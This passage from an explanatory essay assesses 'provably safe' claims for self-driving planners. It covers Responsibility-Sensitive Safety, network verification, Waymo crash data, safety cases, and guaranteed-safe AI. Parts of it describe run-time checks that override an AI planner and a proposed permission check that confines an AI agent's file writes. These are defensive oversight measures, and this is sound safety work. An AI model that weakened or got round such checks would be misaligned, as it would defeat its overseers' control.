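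Engineers could instead start from the KeYmaera X model of RSS and check whether the network brakes whenever RSS requires it. This would replace the assumption of constant speed with a worst-case limit on braking, which a real driver could still exceed.

A proof about a network also applies only to the weights that the verifier examined. Suppose retraining changes one weight in the invented network, so that Q(accelerate) becomes 2h₁ − 0.5h₂. At a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 14, so the value is 20 − 7 = 13. The car now accelerates in a state where the earlier proof ruled that out. Rounding the weights to fit the network on a cheaper chip could have the same effect.

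Engineers have to verify the network again after each change. Teuber and colleagues' method lets them keep the proof about the driving model and repeat only the network check, which took minutes for cruise control and hours for the aircraft networks. A developer who retrains a much larger planner every week would need a verifier that can handle a network of that size.

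## Judging a claim that a planner has been proved safe

A company that calls its planner "provably safe" may have proved something that doesn't apply to the car it sells. An assessor can work out what the claim covers by asking six questions in order:

1. What object does the proof cover? If it covers only a set of rules, the developer needs a separate argument that the car follows them.
2. Which specification does the object meet? "Never collides", "never causes a collision" and "never accelerates within 12 m of the car ahead" are very different promises.
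3. What does the proof assume? The answer should include numbers, such as the hardest braking it allows for in the car ahead.
4. How often do the assumptions hold on the road? Only measurements can answer this.
5. What enforces the result while the car drives? A monitor that another component can overrule is not enough.
6. What did the developer leave to testing?

### The 2017 claim and Mobileye's current one

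In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a "100% guarantee" that the planning module will make no mistake for which the autonomous car is responsible. Mobileye now presents RSS on its website as five rules, with an explanation of what a car does under each. The two claims give different answers:

| Question | 2017 paper | Mobileye's website |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Any planner behind the run-time check | The behaviour of "the AV", with no software version |
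| Specification | The car causes no crash | Five rules, including a duty to avoid crashes that others cause |
| Assumptions | A correct description of the scene, and other road users within set limits | Formulas for distances, without the values Mobileye uses |
| How often they hold | No measured rate | No measured rate |
| Enforcement | A value of −∞ for every command that is not cautious, plus a fallback | The car brakes when the gap is too short; no account of what ensures this |
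| Left to testing | Perception, the controls and the quality of the driving | Not specified |

The 2017 paper is clear about the object and the specification. It is weak on the fourth question because the guarantee is 100% only for drives on which nobody exceeds the limits, and the paper doesn't estimate how many drives meet that condition.

Mobileye claims more on its website than the theorem supports. For example, it says that if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings, as long as it doesn't cause another collision. This requirement is sensible, but it falls under the duty of evasive action, and there is no proof that such action will succeed. The website also lists standards, including one from the China ITS Industry Alliance that uses RSS to define minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper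 responses. Such a standard shows that an industry body accepts the definitions, but it isn't evidence that a particular car meets them.

Outsiders may soon have more evidence to judge by. Mobileye announced in June that it will launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). If the company publishes its mileage, anyone will be able to compare the service's crash rate with that of human drivers.

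### Blame and harm

The specification "causes no crash" is the most disputed part of RSS. Its defenders start from the fact that absolute safety is impossible in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts gradually settle what "reasonable" means, and the answer changes over time. A stricter interpretation could require a car to change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such a car would block traffic in most societies.

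RSS is meant to formalize common-sense judgement, not legal fault, so under RSS a car with a green light shares responsibility for a crash it had time to avoid.

Another argument for RSS is that it helps explain accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that, when a self-driving car kills a child, people would be satisfied to hear that such cars have half as many accidents as human drivers. With RSS, investigators can at least check who exceeded which limit.

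The criticism is that a car can satisfy the specification and still do harm that it could have prevented or reduced. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a main road 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). On such a road, RSS lets the car assume that pedestrians will stay on the pavement. After a response time of half a second, the car has 12.5 m left. It hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h if it brakes at 6 m/s², at 18 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s², and at 54 km/h if it doesn't brake. Under RSS, the car is not to blame in any of these cases, because the duty of evasive action applies only when the car can avoid the crash. If the car had been travelling at 10 m/s, it would have stopped with more than 6 m to spare at either braking rate.

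Although any competent engineer would make the car brake, the theorem would also hold for a car that didn't, so an assessor has to ask about impact speeds separately.

Many crashes that begin with someone else's mistake are avoidable. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of a driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Although Waymo was simulating its own product, the results suggest that a specification covering only crashes the car would be blamed for leaves out many deaths the car could prevent.

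I think RSS is best treated as a minimum requirement. A developer can prove that the car doesn't cause crashes and then measure how many people are hurt, whoever is at fault.

### The case against relying on mileage

The obvious alternative to a proof is to drive a long way and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a short lemma to show why this is hard for rare events. Suppose a system fails with probability p, below 0.1, in each of a series of independent trials. The probability that it shows no failure in 1/p trials is

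(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2p × 1/p) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

The middle step uses the inequality 1 − x ≥ e^(−2x), which holds for small x. The bound is loose, since the true probability is between 35% and 37%. A developer whose target is one fatal accident per 10^9 hours, but whose car causes one per 10^8, would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 10^8 hours of driving. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about three times as many hours.

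The paper puts the human fatality rate at 10^−6 per hour of driving and argues that society will expect machines to be a thousand times better. That gives a target of 10^−9 per hour, which the paper compares to the probability that a wing falls off an aircraft in mid-air. This target is one death in a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

The paper's figure for human drivers is too high. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 1.17 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2017 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. At 30 mph, these rates are 3.5 × 10^−7 and 3.3 × 10^−7 deaths per hour, about a third of the paper's figure. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02. NHTSA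 counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is lower still.

Correcting the error strengthens the paper's argument. A car a thousand times safer than the 2025 average would have one death per 91 billion miles, so even the lemma's 1/p trials would take three times the distance the paper estimated.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the count must start again after any change to the software, even to one line, because the new version may behave differently and meet different situations. Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate perfectly may still be wrong about the next planner's. The new planner might make odd movements that confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

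### What driverless fleets have shown

The lemma applies to extremely rare events. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

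The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. The counts include every crash regardless of fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
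| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate for injuries was 81% lower. Results by city ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower.

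Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports from the IIHS study that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Every ordinary rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so these reductions would leave Waymo's cars striking another vehicle about nine times for every 60 times they were struck. Under RSS, the driver behind would normally be at fault when a Waymo car is struck, so a planner could never be at fault under RSS and still be in all of those crashes.

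These records provide substantial evidence without any theorem about the planner. They cover the whole service, including perception, brakes, remote staff and the behaviour of real drivers, all of which the RSS proof must assume or leave out. But they apply only to surface streets in a few cities with little snow. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

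Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Showing a death rate below the 2025 national average at 95% confidence would take about 273 million miles with no deaths, or about 430 million with one.

The figures also pool many software releases, so they don't directly show that the latest one is safe. Monitoring can catch a bad release if the effect is large. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about 13 in 10 million miles instead of 7, which is enough to trigger a statistical alarm more often than not. The company drives millions of miles a week, so detection might take only a few weeks, but people would be hurt in the meantime. A proof about the run-time check would still hold after the update if the check stayed the same.

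According to IIHS, American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies. IIHS considers this system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless vehicles.

### Combining proof, tests and monitoring

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one to decide whether to release software, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

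Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a method called AMLAS-RL for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned planner. It has six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the engineers can train and test against.
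3. Write plans for training, internal tests and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan.
4. Train the planner, record the design choices and run the internal tests.
5. Have a separate team carry out the verification plan.
6. Test the planner inside the complete system and log its failures.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. It passed its internal tests. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle. They also used PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities for a simplified model, which they had built from 5,000 further trials:

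| Requirement | Random trials | Starting near the obstacle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at least 60% of the time | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle at most 10% of the time | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met every requirement on average but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. If failures appeared after deployment, the team might decide from the log to add a shield that overrides dangerous commands, a check that the 2017 design has from the beginning.

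The numbers in this example also need careful reading. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57%, which is below the requirement. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and an average of 15.5 can include many missions that exceed 20. The printed PRISM formulas also mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula requires a collision at least 60% of the time. The reported results are clearly for the intended property, but a model checker would have accepted either version.

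A developer could organize a safety case for the 2017 design along these lines:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks every command that is not cautious | Machine-checked proof, tests of the code | Blocked commands that still reached the controls |
| Other drivers stay within the assumed limits | Recordings of traffic | Cars ahead that brake harder than 8 m/s² |
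| The car detects dangerous situations | Tests on recorded scenes, analysis of shared sensor failures | Disagreements between sensor systems |
| The planner seldom needs the check | Simulation with the check only recording | Interventions per hour |
| The car hurts fewer people than human drivers do | Simulated and supervised driving | Injuries per million miles, whoever is at fault |

The proof supports only the first claim, but it is valuable because that claim covers rare combinations of events that no amount of testing would reach.

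### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same pattern to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines the property the system should have, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs, but it holds only relative to the world model.

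RSS fits this description well. Its world model is the equations of motion plus the limits on other road users, its specification is that the car causes no crash, and its verifier is the inductive proof plus the run-time check. Driving is an unusually favourable case because the physics of stopping can be written in a few lines, a collision is easy to recognize, and a car in trouble can usually brake.

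The most serious objection is that an accurate world model is hard to build. Koopman and colleagues found that even braking distances depend on ice, slopes and worn tyres in ways that a single set of values can't capture. The model for an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts would have to describe how people respond, and no known equations do that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety among its research aims, acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

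One response is to learn the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced. The proposal is a research programme rather than a finished method, and it must also overcome the 2017 objection to simulators that a model accurate for one policy may be wrong about the situations another policy creates.

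Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that formal definitions of harm and causation would let us specify that a system causes no harm. RSS needed long definitions to do this for vehicles alone, and people still dispute whether "not to blame" is the right goal. It is much less clear what would count as harmful financial advice, or how long afterwards to look for the harm.

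Many tasks also lack a safe fallback. An AI system that stops halfway through a surgical operation, or while balancing a power grid, may do more damage than one that continues. The induction behind the run-time check works only if the system can always reach a safe state from its current one.

Narrower guarantees are more realistic. The *Singapore Consensus* describes research on turning parts of what a network has learned into formally verified code. It compares this to how a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not to recognize their own mother. Computer permissions are another promising case, because software follows exact rules. A developer could add a check that blocks any command that would write outside an AI agent's own folder, and prove that the agent never writes there. The proof would hold for every agent behind the check, but it wouldn't show that the files inside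 the folder were harmless.
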